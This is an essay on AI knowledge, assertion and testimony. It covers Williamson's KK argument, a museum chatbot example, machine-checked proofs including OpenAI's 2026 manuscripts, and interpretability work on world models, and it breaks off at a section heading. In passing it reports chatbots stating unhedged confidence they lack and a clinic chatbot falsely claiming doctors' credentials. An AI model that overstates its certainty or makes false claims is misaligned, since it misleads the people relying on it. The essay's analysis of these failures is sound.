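Williamson's argument against KK concerns a short-sighted man, Mr. Magoo, who is looking at a distant tree. Suppose that it is 666 inches tall. Magoo can see that it isn't 0 inches tall, but he can't judge heights to the nearest inch, and he knows this about himself. So he knows, for example, that if the tree were 101 inches tall, he wouldn't know that it wasn't 100. The argument then goes as follows:

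1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By KK, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it wasn't 0 inches tall.
4. He puts these together and deduces that the tree is not 1 inch tall, so now he knows that too.
5. The same reasoning takes him from 1 inch to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to 666.

Magoo ends up knowing that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is impossible because the tree is 666 inches tall. Williamson concludes that KK is false. For some height, Magoo knows that the tree isn't that tall but doesn't know that he knows it.

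A defender of KK can reject a different step in the argument. Perhaps people don't always know what they deduce from things they know, since small risks of error could build up over hundreds of deductions. Or perhaps Magoo doesn't know exactly how bad his eyesight is at every height. These replies leave KK defensible, but they don't help the museum much, because its problem is simpler. If a true belief becomes knowledge by being reliably formed, then knowing that one knows requires a second reliably formed belief, about the first. A system that judges pots reliably may not be reliable at assessing its own judgments.

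Suppose the builders have trained the chatbot to put "I know" before every answer. Over the 1,000 test fragments, it would print those words 960 times with a right answer and 40 times with a wrong one. That may look like a reliable way of detecting knowledge, but the chatbot would print "I know" just as often if the classifier were broken. Zalabardo's ratio, which gave 40 for the classifier's "Toltec" labels, makes the difference clear. Suppose, generously, that every right answer is knowledge. Then

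$$\frac{P(\text{prints "I know"} \mid \text{it knows})}{P(\text{prints "I know"} \mid \text{it does not know})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

A ratio of 1 means that the visitor learns nothing from the words. So the system could know that a piece is Toltec and still have no good basis for saying that it knows.

A different chatbot might print "I know" for clean fragments and "probably" for blackened ones. It would then use "I know" for 930 of the 960 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, and the ratio would rise to about 1.9. That is still low, but the phrase would now give some indication of whether an answer is right. *The Polite Liar* argues that training pushes language models away from such hedging, because the people who rate their answers prefer confident ones to admissions of doubt. It adds that a model could print only unqualified sentences even if its internal confidence scores perfectly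 matched its success rate.

The pottery expert who distrusts her eye has the opposite problem. She knows that a piece is Toltec but doesn't know that she knows. Williamson's rule permits her to say that it is Toltec before the laboratory tests, but she can't tell that it does, so it is reasonable for her to wait.

### Does a chatbot assert anything?

Neither account of assertion applies to the chatbot unless its sentences are assertions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that such sentences don't even mean anything. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge her statement false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" meant. They extend the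 point to all words, since any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it to one of them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing suitable to settle what its words refer to. It learns to predict tokens, short strings of characters that are often only parts of words. If it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together, not about bats or pots. On this view, nothing settles whether the "I" in the chatbot's sentence refers to the chatbot, the classifier or the museum, so the sentence is neither true nor false. It seems meaningful because readers interpret it as if a competent speaker had written it, as they might if an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning, and they accept that people can gain knowledge by relying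 on it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Mandelkern and Linzen's view that a word's history can supply what the model lacks. Suppose Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano from a website that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof of the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she has no true beliefs about him. She refers to him because she got the name from people who use it for him, and a language model also gets its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that someone who borrows a word must intend to use it as others do. As Saul Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor.

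One of their reasons for denying models even an unspoken intention of this kind is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. That is true only of the first step. Later layers adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens before it, so "bat" has different numbers after a mention of caves than after a mention of cricket. This doesn't show that the network intends anything, but it does mean that the network can process the two uses differently.

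Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that the outputs are literally meaningless but denies that people who talk to chatbots are confused. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such programs could induce delusions in normal people, but Mallory compares the secretary to a theatergoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed the machine was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

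People can also use make-believe to learn about the world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but the listener learns where Crotone is. Likewise, according to Mallory, we pretend to ask a pocket calculator questions, and we learn from its "answers" because it is reliable. The chatbot's "I know" would then be a line spoken by a fictional character, and whether to trust the line would depend on the software that generates it.

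Williams and Bayne object that the make-believe view treats a chatbot as just a more convincing prop than a calculator. They think the two differ in substance, because chatbots switch between stating, asking, warning and storytelling, and can often defend or correct what they have stated. The view also has trouble accounting for complaints. A dealer who overpays for a pot because a chatbot vouched for it will want someone to answer for the mistake, but nobody can hold a fictional character to its word.

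When a chatbot says "I know", the one answerable for the claim might be whoever deployed it. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, compares a machine's speech to that of a child sent to buy flour, who voices her father's request. He holds that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, likewise propose that artificial speakers typically act as proxies for their human creators. They say that some of these machines, such as a police department's system that issues traffic fines, meet the conditions for performing speech acts in that role.

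A German court has taken a similar view, ruling against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot said two doctors held specialist titles they didn't have (Eckert 2026, *Liability for AI*). The ruling was not yet final when Eckert wrote.

Who a general-purpose chatbot speaks for is harder to say, since there may be nobody at the company that made it who has an opinion about the visitor's pot. Löhr argues that even an identifiable company doesn't take on every commitment. If a home assistant that is still learning its owner's habits wrongly says the sun is shining, the company may owe its customers a working product, but in his view it doesn't owe the owner an apology. The German case suggests that he excuses companies too readily, because the clinic had to answer for particular sentences. But that case concerned legal liability, while Löhr's claim is about what one speaker owes another.

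Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, but this doesn't make the systems asserters. As Williams and Bayne report their argument, a proxy who reads from someone else's script asserts nothing herself, but one who is free to speak for a client makes assertions about what the client thinks, and others can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot that composes its own sentences looks more like the second kind of proxy, so calling it a proxy doesn't settle whether it can assert.

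Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text meets neither requirement, while one that developers have tuned for correctness may meet the first but still can't be sanctioned. They conclude that current chatbots do not assert, although some come closer than others.

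Williams and Bayne think a speaker can come close to asserting something without fully asserting it. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!" She barely understands the practice of making claims, but she is doing more than making a noise. They call this proto-assertion and say that advanced chatbots do something comparable, with a different mix of strengths. Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to a degree. Williams and Bayne answer that children seem to acquire the ability piecemeal, much as they learn to walk. They give a similar answer to arguments like the one in Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. A full grasp of other minds may be necessary for full assertion, but requiring it for proto-assertion would rule out toddlers.

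The comparison between chatbots and toddlers convincingly describes the abilities involved. But adults rely on what chatbots say more than they would rely on a toddler's report about the zoo. A half-formed ability to assert is a bigger problem when the audience treats what it produces as full assertions.

### What could make a machine answerable

Butlin and Viebahn hold that others can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. Chatbots can meet the first two conditions, since users remember which ones are reliable and developers train them on people's assessments. To show that meeting those two isn't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It tracks its reputation, in a way, but nobody would say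 that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that a system would have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much else too. It can't defend a reading or use words for anything except reporting a temperature, and if engineers gave it those abilities, we would be less sure that it asserts nothing. That is plausible, but the thermometer would still have nothing to lose.

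If the purpose of a sanction is to make future claims more trustworthy, a machine may not need interests to be subject to it. The museum could keep a public record of the chatbot's confirmed mistakes and stop it from saying "I know" about any type of fragment on which it does badly. After a run of errors on blackened pieces, for example, it would have to print "probably" until its results improved. The chatbot would lose standing because visitors would rely on it less, even though this would not harm it. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a stricter condition for high-stakes uses, under which a system could assert something only if it could produce a warrant that others can challenge.

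Neither arrangement helps the dealer who has already overpaid. The chatbot has no money to return, and it loses nothing by apologizing. Löhr would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots than conclude that they don't speak at all. That might explain the conversation better, but the dealer would still have to seek repayment from a person or an institution.

In the table below, the fragment really is Toltec. The chatbot repeats the classifier's answer and always adds "I know". The expert is the one who does not trust her visual judgment until laboratory tests confirm it.

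| | Knowing | Asserting | Being entitled to assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent classifier | Only if its output counts as a belief and reliability is enough | No, it only produces a label | Does not arise |
| Chatbot trained to say "I know" | Only if the classifier's success counts as its own | Partly at most | "It's Toltec": by the knowledge rule, if it knows. "I know": no |
| Human expert | Yes, even before the tests | Yes, when she reports a result | "It's Toltec": by the knowledge rule, even before the tests. "I know": only after them |

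## When someone else vouches for the claim

The museum's chatbot may be unable to defend "This piece is Toltec", but a curator could defend it by telling the visitor how the classifier scored in its tests. People depend on this kind of backing for much of what they believe. Most people who believe smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies, and many couldn't tell a good study from a bad one.

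### An experiment with 99 authors

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that scientists are in the same position, even about their own results. His example is a 99-author physics paper about short-lived "charmed" particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through the pictures, measured 300,000 events that looked interesting, and found 47 that involved a charmed particle. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Hardwig adds that many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

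A smaller project can have the same structure. Ann measures the strength of a particle beam, and Ben counts tracks in the pictures. Carla trusts Ann's measurement and uses it to work out how many particles hit the target. Dev trusts Carla's figure and Ben's count and uses them to calculate how often a collision produces a charmed particle. Erin reads Dev's paper and believes it. If there is no other way to find the answer, no one person has all the evidence for it.

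Hardwig thinks we must say that the group's work produces knowledge, because otherwise much of science would produce none. He offers two accounts of who has it. Perhaps Dev and Erin know the answer "vicariously", without having the evidence and maybe without fully understanding what they know. Or perhaps only the community of all five knows it, so that Dev may say "we know" but not "I know". The second account keeps the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it, but makes the knower a group rather than a person. Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers, though he suspects the second account will be easier to accept.

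The first account sounds strange mainly because Hardwig denies that an expert's word is evidence for what she says. He argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layman learns that an expert has evidence for it. But epistemologists normally count testimony as evidence, and his own example gives them a reason to. Dev took both of his starting points on trust. If testimony isn't evidence, Dev has hardly any evidence for his result, and Erin is relying on someone no better placed than a layman. If testimony is evidence, both of them can know the answer in a fairly ordinary way.

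Hardwig also argues that a chain of people who take one another's word must end with someone who has evidence beyond another person's word. This claim is harder to deny. In the small project, the chain ends with Ann at the beam and Ben at the pictures.

### Can a group know what none of its members knows?

The philosopher Alexander Bird takes the idea of a knowing community further. In *Social Knowing* (2010), he imagines that a Dr. N. publishes a discovery in a minor field. Years later, Dr. N. has died, and everyone who reviewed or read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then a scientist finds the paper through an index and uses it. Bird thinks the scientific community knew the result even when no living person did, because the community's normal procedures for finding truths had produced it and it was available to anyone who needed it.

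Jennifer Lackey disagrees in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014), arguing that knowledge should guide what a knower does and says. Suppose Dr. N.'s paper had shown that a common drug damages the kidneys. Doctors would have kept prescribing the drug while nobody remembered the paper, and it would be unfair to accuse the medical profession of knowingly harming its patients. Bird could answer that people also know things they aren't thinking about, such as an old address. But a person usually recalls the address when she needs it, whereas nothing would have reminded the doctors of the paper, so it seems more accurate to say that they could have found out than that they knew.

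This objection doesn't affect the physicists, who use their result and can defend it together. *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* (de Ridder, 2014) gives a narrower account that also covers them. De Ridder calls knowledge collective when scientists depend on one another so heavily that only a group can meet the justification requirement. Dr. N.'s discovery wouldn't qualify if he could justify it alone.

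### The four-color theorem

In each of these cases, some person once had each piece of the evidence. In 1976, mathematicians had to decide what to make of a proof for which this wasn't true.

According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved it with the help of a computer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

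1. Suppose that some maps need five colors, and take the smallest of them.
2. This map must contain at least one of a list of more than 1,400 arrangements of neighboring regions. Appel and Haken established this largely by hand.
3. If a map contains one of these arrangements, there is a smaller map whose four-coloring can be turned into a four-coloring of the original. The computer checked this for every arrangement on the list, which took more than 1,000 hours.
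4. The smaller map does have a four-coloring, because the original was the smallest map without one.
5. So the original has a four-coloring too, which contradicts the first step.

Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that nobody can survey this proof, meaning go through it and see that it works. No one had done the third step by hand or was ever likely to. He concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly because of an experiment with a machine, so their knowledge of it was empirical, like knowledge in physics.

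Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon proves many theorems that other Martians can follow, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check. The Martians trust him so much that their textbooks start to give "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form as an appeal to Simon. The difference is that we have independent evidence that computers are reliable.

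Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that relying on a computer need not make the knowledge empirical. A mathematician who works through a long proof on paper needs her eyes to read her earlier lines, but her eyesight only gives her access to the reasoning and isn't part of what justifies the theorem. Burge thinks something similar is true of statements from other people. If we understand a statement, we are entitled to accept it unless we have a reason for doubt, because an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source. He extends this entitlement to the output of computers.

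Burge is persuasive about the mathematician's eyesight, but the entitlement to accept machine output looks much weaker now that chatbots so easily produce intelligible falsehoods. The sentence "This piece is Toltec" is just as intelligible when the museum has disconnected the classifier. In any case, he and Tymoczko disagree about what kind of knowledge *people* have of the theorem, and people could have either kind even if the computer knew nothing.

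In 2005, Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the theorem in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a system for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. He started from a simpler version of the argument, with 633 arrangements, that other mathematicians had published in the 1990s, and he formalized both the computation and the parts that people had previously checked by hand. Accepting the 1976 proof meant trusting programs written for that one problem and hundreds of pages of diagrams, in which a reader later found a mistake that Appel and Haken were able to repair. Gonthier's readers still have to trust the hardware and Coq's kernel, the fairly small program that checks each inference, which many other projects also use. They also have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem. The proof is no easier to survey than before, but there are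 far fewer places where an error could go unnoticed.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Gonthier's check didn't help mathematicians see *why* four colors are enough. But understanding a proof doesn't guarantee that it is right. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the theorem was easy for mathematicians to follow, and they accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a gap.

It is now possible to check a proof that no one fully understands. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November 2026 the company Axiom Math had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spanning tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. Outside experts were satisfied with the work. Axiom said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. The result is more secure than it was, but that doesn't mean anyone understands the whole proof.

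### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results, including claimed solutions to famous problems. Many come with a formal proof in Lean, a language that serves the same purpose as Coq. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results were released with formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) gives about 42% of the main results, which may include proofs that OpenAI added later.

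The first problems appeared within a day. According to Retraction Watch's news digest *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error broke an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. Accounts differ on who found it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

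Mistakes in other OpenAI papers give some idea of what a closer reading might reveal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven of OpenAI's preprints on central problems. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. This is an account of the tool's successes, not a neutral test, but it is consistent with Sutherland's expectation that many faulty proofs will be fixable.

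It is too early to compare error rates for the manuscripts with and without Lean proofs. The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the errors found so far, and most of the manuscripts have had few close readers. Any step of the argument may be wrong in a manuscript without a Lean proof. If there is a Lean proof, though, the steps in the code are very probably right, and the main risk is that the code proves something other than what readers think it does.

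OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, has this problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that some estimates in the code require stronger conditions than those in the written proof. Hansen nevertheless believes the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written argument.

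In other cases, the proved theorem itself doesn't match the claim. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the Lean code proves a weak kind of existence that the official problem statement explicitly excludes. A Lean proof may also cover only part of a result. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families in the October release without running any of the code, and labeled 19 as having a formal proof of the headline result and another five as having one only for a companion result.

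Such mismatches are common even when people try hard to avoid them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalized 50 theorem statements by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in the researchers' versions for 11 of the 50 papers.

A Lean proof therefore reduces the work of checking a result, but someone still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended theorem. That takes expertise, but it is much easier than reading 200 pages of argument, which in this release may not even be possible. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said one of the papers was so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Once experts have compared the statements, the formalized results deserve much more confidence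 than the others.

A correct, formalized manuscript that nobody has read resembles Dr. N.'s forgotten paper, except that Dr. N. once understood his discovery and perhaps no person has ever understood this one. Bird could say that the mathematical community already knows the theorem, provided that running Lean counts as one of the community's procedures for finding truths. On Lackey's view, the community doesn't know it until the theorem guides what someone does or says.

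### What a track record supports

Most systems don't produce proofs, so a person who vouches for them has to rely on their record. Suppose the museum tests a new classifier on 300 fragments and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

When $p$ is 1%, this comes to about 0.049. So a classifier that was wrong at least 1% of the time would have less than a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. Statisticians would say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what one expected before the test.) As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so a curator who wants to show that the rate is below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without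 a mistake.

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 photographs show only 30 fragments, each from ten angles, and the classifier tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, then the museum has effectively run about 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. Repeated reviews by similar AI systems have the same weakness. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding system, reviewed a repaired proof three more times and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

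The result also applies only to cases like the ones in the test. If 15 of the 300 fragments were blackened by fire, the record shows only that the error rate on blackened pieces is below about 18%, which wouldn't reassure a dealer who has one. If none were blackened, the record sets no limit on the error rate for such pieces. If the builders update the classifier, the record describes a program that the museum no longer uses.

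Finally, the failures have to be included. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Even if all 722 manuscripts were correct, this wouldn't show how often the model is right when it claims to have solved a problem. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help, but mathematicians would also need to know how often the model produced a convincing proof that was wrong.

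### Who ends up knowing

Operators sometimes vouch for a system without claiming to have followed its reasoning. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments an AI system generated. Mathematicians then know whom to hold responsible if a proof fails. But taking responsibility for a proof is not evidence that it is correct, and how much the company's assurance should count depends on how well it checked the proofs.

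Helping to examine a claim can be mistaken for vouching for it. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis joined a group to examine the result. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group stressed in an open letter that its participation did not certify the result.

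An operator who has good grounds for trusting a system's answer can gain knowledge from it. A mathematician can run a Lean proof, confirm that the formal statement is the right one, and come to know the theorem without understanding the argument. A curator can learn from the classifier that a piece is Toltec if she knows that its record on pieces of that kind is good enough. Both use the machine as a source of information, much as they would use a thermometer.

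None of this gives the system knowledge. If the classifier has no beliefs, the curator's confidence in it can't give it any. If it does have beliefs, and reliability is enough for knowledge, then it knew the answer before she tested it, just as the pottery expert knew before her colleagues discovered that she did. On Sellars's stricter view, the system would have to grasp for itself that its test results are a reason to trust it, and the curator can't do that for it.

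To include the system in a community that knows, as in Hardwig's second account, we would already have to think that it knows something, because the members in Hardwig's example each know something before their knowledge is combined. Physicists also don't list their particle detectors as authors. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) makes a more modest proposal. It assumes that current AI systems have no mental states and so can't literally testify, but recommends treating them as if they had them when deciding how far to rely on them. A curator can then ask what she would ask about a human expert, such as how often the classifier is right and about which pots, without assuming that it knows anything.

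This leaves Hardwig's point that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If no person has followed a Lean-checked proof, the chain ends with a program. It is more reasonable to let the chain end with a reliable process, as long as somebody has good grounds for relying on it, than to conclude that nobody knows the theorem or that the program does. People already learn the temperature this way, from thermometers that know nothing. The visitor can therefore learn from the curator that the fragment is Toltec even if the classifier knows nothing, but only if the curator has looked at the test results and noticed whether the fragment is burnt.

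## Which accounts of knowledge language models satisfy

The pottery classifier is a poor candidate for knowledge because it outputs one word and does nothing else with it. A language model is a better candidate because it can also answer questions about where the Toltecs lived, who came after them and how archaeologists date their pots, and its answers are mostly consistent with each other.

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it until the tokens that came next get high probabilities. They usually adjust it again so that it produces answers people rate highly. To answer a question, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

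Truth is not part of this description. Whether such a system knows anything depends partly on what training has produced inside the network and partly on what "knows" requires.

### Instrumental knowledge

*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) contrasts the "instrumental knowledge" of language models with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. In January 2026 Paul gave three conditions for instrumental knowledge: the answer is true, the model is in a state that guides its successful use of next-word prediction, and the process is reliable.

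Suppose a traveler asks a chatbot which city Koraku-en, a famous Japanese garden, is in, and it answers "Okayama". The answer is true, and training has left the network in a state that makes "Okayama" a likely continuation of sentences about the garden's location. Reliability is harder to check. Tokyo has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen, so a model that outputs "Okayama" for any similar name will mislead some travelers. A model that gets both gardens right may still do badly on gardens that few people have written about. As with the blackened pots, its measured reliability depends on how broadly we describe what it is doing.

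On many subjects, though, models do meet the conditions. Reliabilists could say that this is enough for knowledge in the ordinary sense, provided that a belief is just a state that guides what its owner does. The fact that the model got everything from text doesn't support scepticism, because the traveler has never been to Okayama either.

The traveler and the model differ in what their information is for. If the traveler believes that the garden is in Okayama, she will buy a ticket there, and if she is wrong, she will end up in the wrong city. Under Paul's conditions, the success that counts for the model is success at using next-word prediction. If every guidebook wrongly placed the garden in Kyoto, a model trained on those books would output "Kyoto" and would predict what guidebooks contain as well as ever. The truth condition would stop us from calling this state knowledge, but the state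 would still do everything that training had shaped it to do.

Instrumental knowledge is only a technical reading of "knows". Models can literally have it, and saying that a model does is informative, because a model that guessed would not have it. But someone who denies that the chatbot knows where the garden is may still agree with Paul about everything that happens in the network.

Goddu and colleagues reject even this much, objecting that it treats models as agents. They point out that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, although it takes knowledge to make and use them. A chatbot does more than a map, because a traveler can ask it where to change trains. A car's navigation system also does more than a map, but few people seriously think that it knows the way. The comparison shows that useful output isn't enough for knowledge, but it leaves open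 whether something inside a language model gives it knowledge that a map lacks.

### World models

Goddu and colleagues also deny that a system could understand causes merely by being able to predict. This claim is easier to investigate, because researchers can look for a world model, an internal representation of how part of the world is arranged and how it works. If language models have world models, the line between instrumental and worldly knowledge is less sharp than it sounds.

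The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with the board game Othello, described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It learned to output mostly legal moves. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

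That result alone doesn't show that the model represents the board, because a powerful enough probe might compute the board from traces of past moves in the network. So the researchers changed the network's internal activity to match a different position, and the moves it produced changed accordingly. They had also left a quarter of the game's possible openings out of the training data, and the model did equally well on those, which rules out simple memorization of games.

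Othello has few rules, so one could object that learning its legal moves is much like learning a grammar. Other work that Goldstein and Levinstein review concerns the real world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could extract rough map coordinates for cities and landmarks from Llama-2, a model trained only on text. In 2025, researchers traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, answered particular questions. The model combined separately stored facts to reach answers that neither gave alone, and many of the same internal features were active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese.

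Other evidence points the other way. A later analysis of the Othello model suggested that it chose moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested models on games, navigation and logic puzzles. They found that some models passed the usual tests despite having incoherent internal representations of the task. Researchers have also described a "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce "B is A". Such a model could correctly locate the garden Koraku-en in Okayama but fail to name it when asked for a famous garden there.

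Language models do, then, have some world models, but these cover particular subjects and don't always fit together. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that even where models fail, they may have representations so complex and sensitive to context that they are hard to use consistently. If so, a model may have something like worldly knowledge of one subject and only instrumental knowledge of another, and readers can't tell which from its fluent prose.

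### One cause behind many answers

On the philosopher Martin Davies's account, tacit knowledge depends on a network's internal workings in a different way. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can satisfy this account, although Davies thought neural networks could not.

For Davies, a chatbot's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is tacit because nobody can read the fact off by opening the program, as one could with a database that contained the sentence. This sense of "tacit" differs from the one that fits the pottery expert, who can't state what guides her, because the chatbot can easily output the fact. Tacit knowledge also has to be more than behavior that happens to fit a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils. W. V. Quine raised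 the general problem of what makes it true that one set of rules guides someone when several fit what she does.

Davies holds that tacit knowledge depends on what causes a system's outputs. Suppose a network outputs "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" and a dozen similar phrases. It may have a separate route from each phrase to the answer, like a student who has memorized a list of questions, or it may use the same component every time. Davies calls such a shared component a causal common factor. On his account, the network has tacit knowledge only if these factors match the pattern of meanings, with one factor for phrases about the Eiffel Tower, another for phrases about the Brandenburg Gate, and so on.

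The two arrangements can produce identical answers, so you have to change something inside the network to tell them apart. If you change one of the separate routes, only the answer to the phrase it handles should change. If you change a common factor, all the answers about the Eiffel Tower should change, but the network should still place the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin.

Budding finds something close to this test in a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who worked on an early language model called GPT-J. It had three stages:

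1. They disrupted the network's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Certain components in the middle layers turned out to matter most.
2. They rewrote the numbers in one of those components so that it linked the Eiffel Tower to Rome.
3. They checked whether the network now gave "Rome" for reworded questions and whether its answers on other subjects had stayed the same.

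The reworded answers mostly changed, and the unrelated ones mostly didn't. Budding calls this compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

Budding also has to answer Davies's objection that related inputs need a common feature to send them all to the same component, whereas in a neural network the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". She replies that it is enough if inputs with similar meanings get similar patterns, as they do in language models, since this can steer them along similar paths. Relaxing the requirement this way is reasonable, because the shared feature mattered only as a means to a shared cause. The objection was also weaker than it looked, because "coffee", like "bat", starts with the same numbers in every sentence. Similarity is needed only when two phrases share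 a meaning without sharing a word.

Peter Hase and colleagues raise a more serious worry. They found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the parts the first stage had picked out. If you can make a network answer "Rome" by changing a place where it didn't store "Paris", you learn little from the edit about how it used to produce "Paris". You may have added a new cause that overrides several old ones. A better test would be to disable a component without writing in a new fact, and see whether all the answers about the tower disappear at once. Even that test could mislead, because networks often have several layers that do much the same job.

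Even if the test succeeds, it is odd to call the result knowledge. After the edit, the network had the same kind of structure behind "Rome" as it previously had behind "Paris". If the old structure was tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris, the new one should be tacit knowledge that it is in Rome, but nobody can know that, because it is false. Davies's conditions, as Budding presents them, don't require the stored rule to be true. This matters less for his original subject, since the rules of a speaker's grammar don't describe anything outside her language that they could get wrong. For facts about the world, "tacit knowledge" in this sense describes only how a claim is stored. For the model to know the fact, the claim must also be true, and the model must not have come to store it by luck.

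Budding sets aside whether her term implies knowledge in any stronger sense. She mentions two reasons to doubt that it does: such states may not involve concepts, and they may serve only narrow purposes, whereas people can use a belief for almost any purpose. Her claim about the models is still substantial, because a network that had memorized each answer separately would fail Davies's test however well it scored.

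### Five definitions and a platypus

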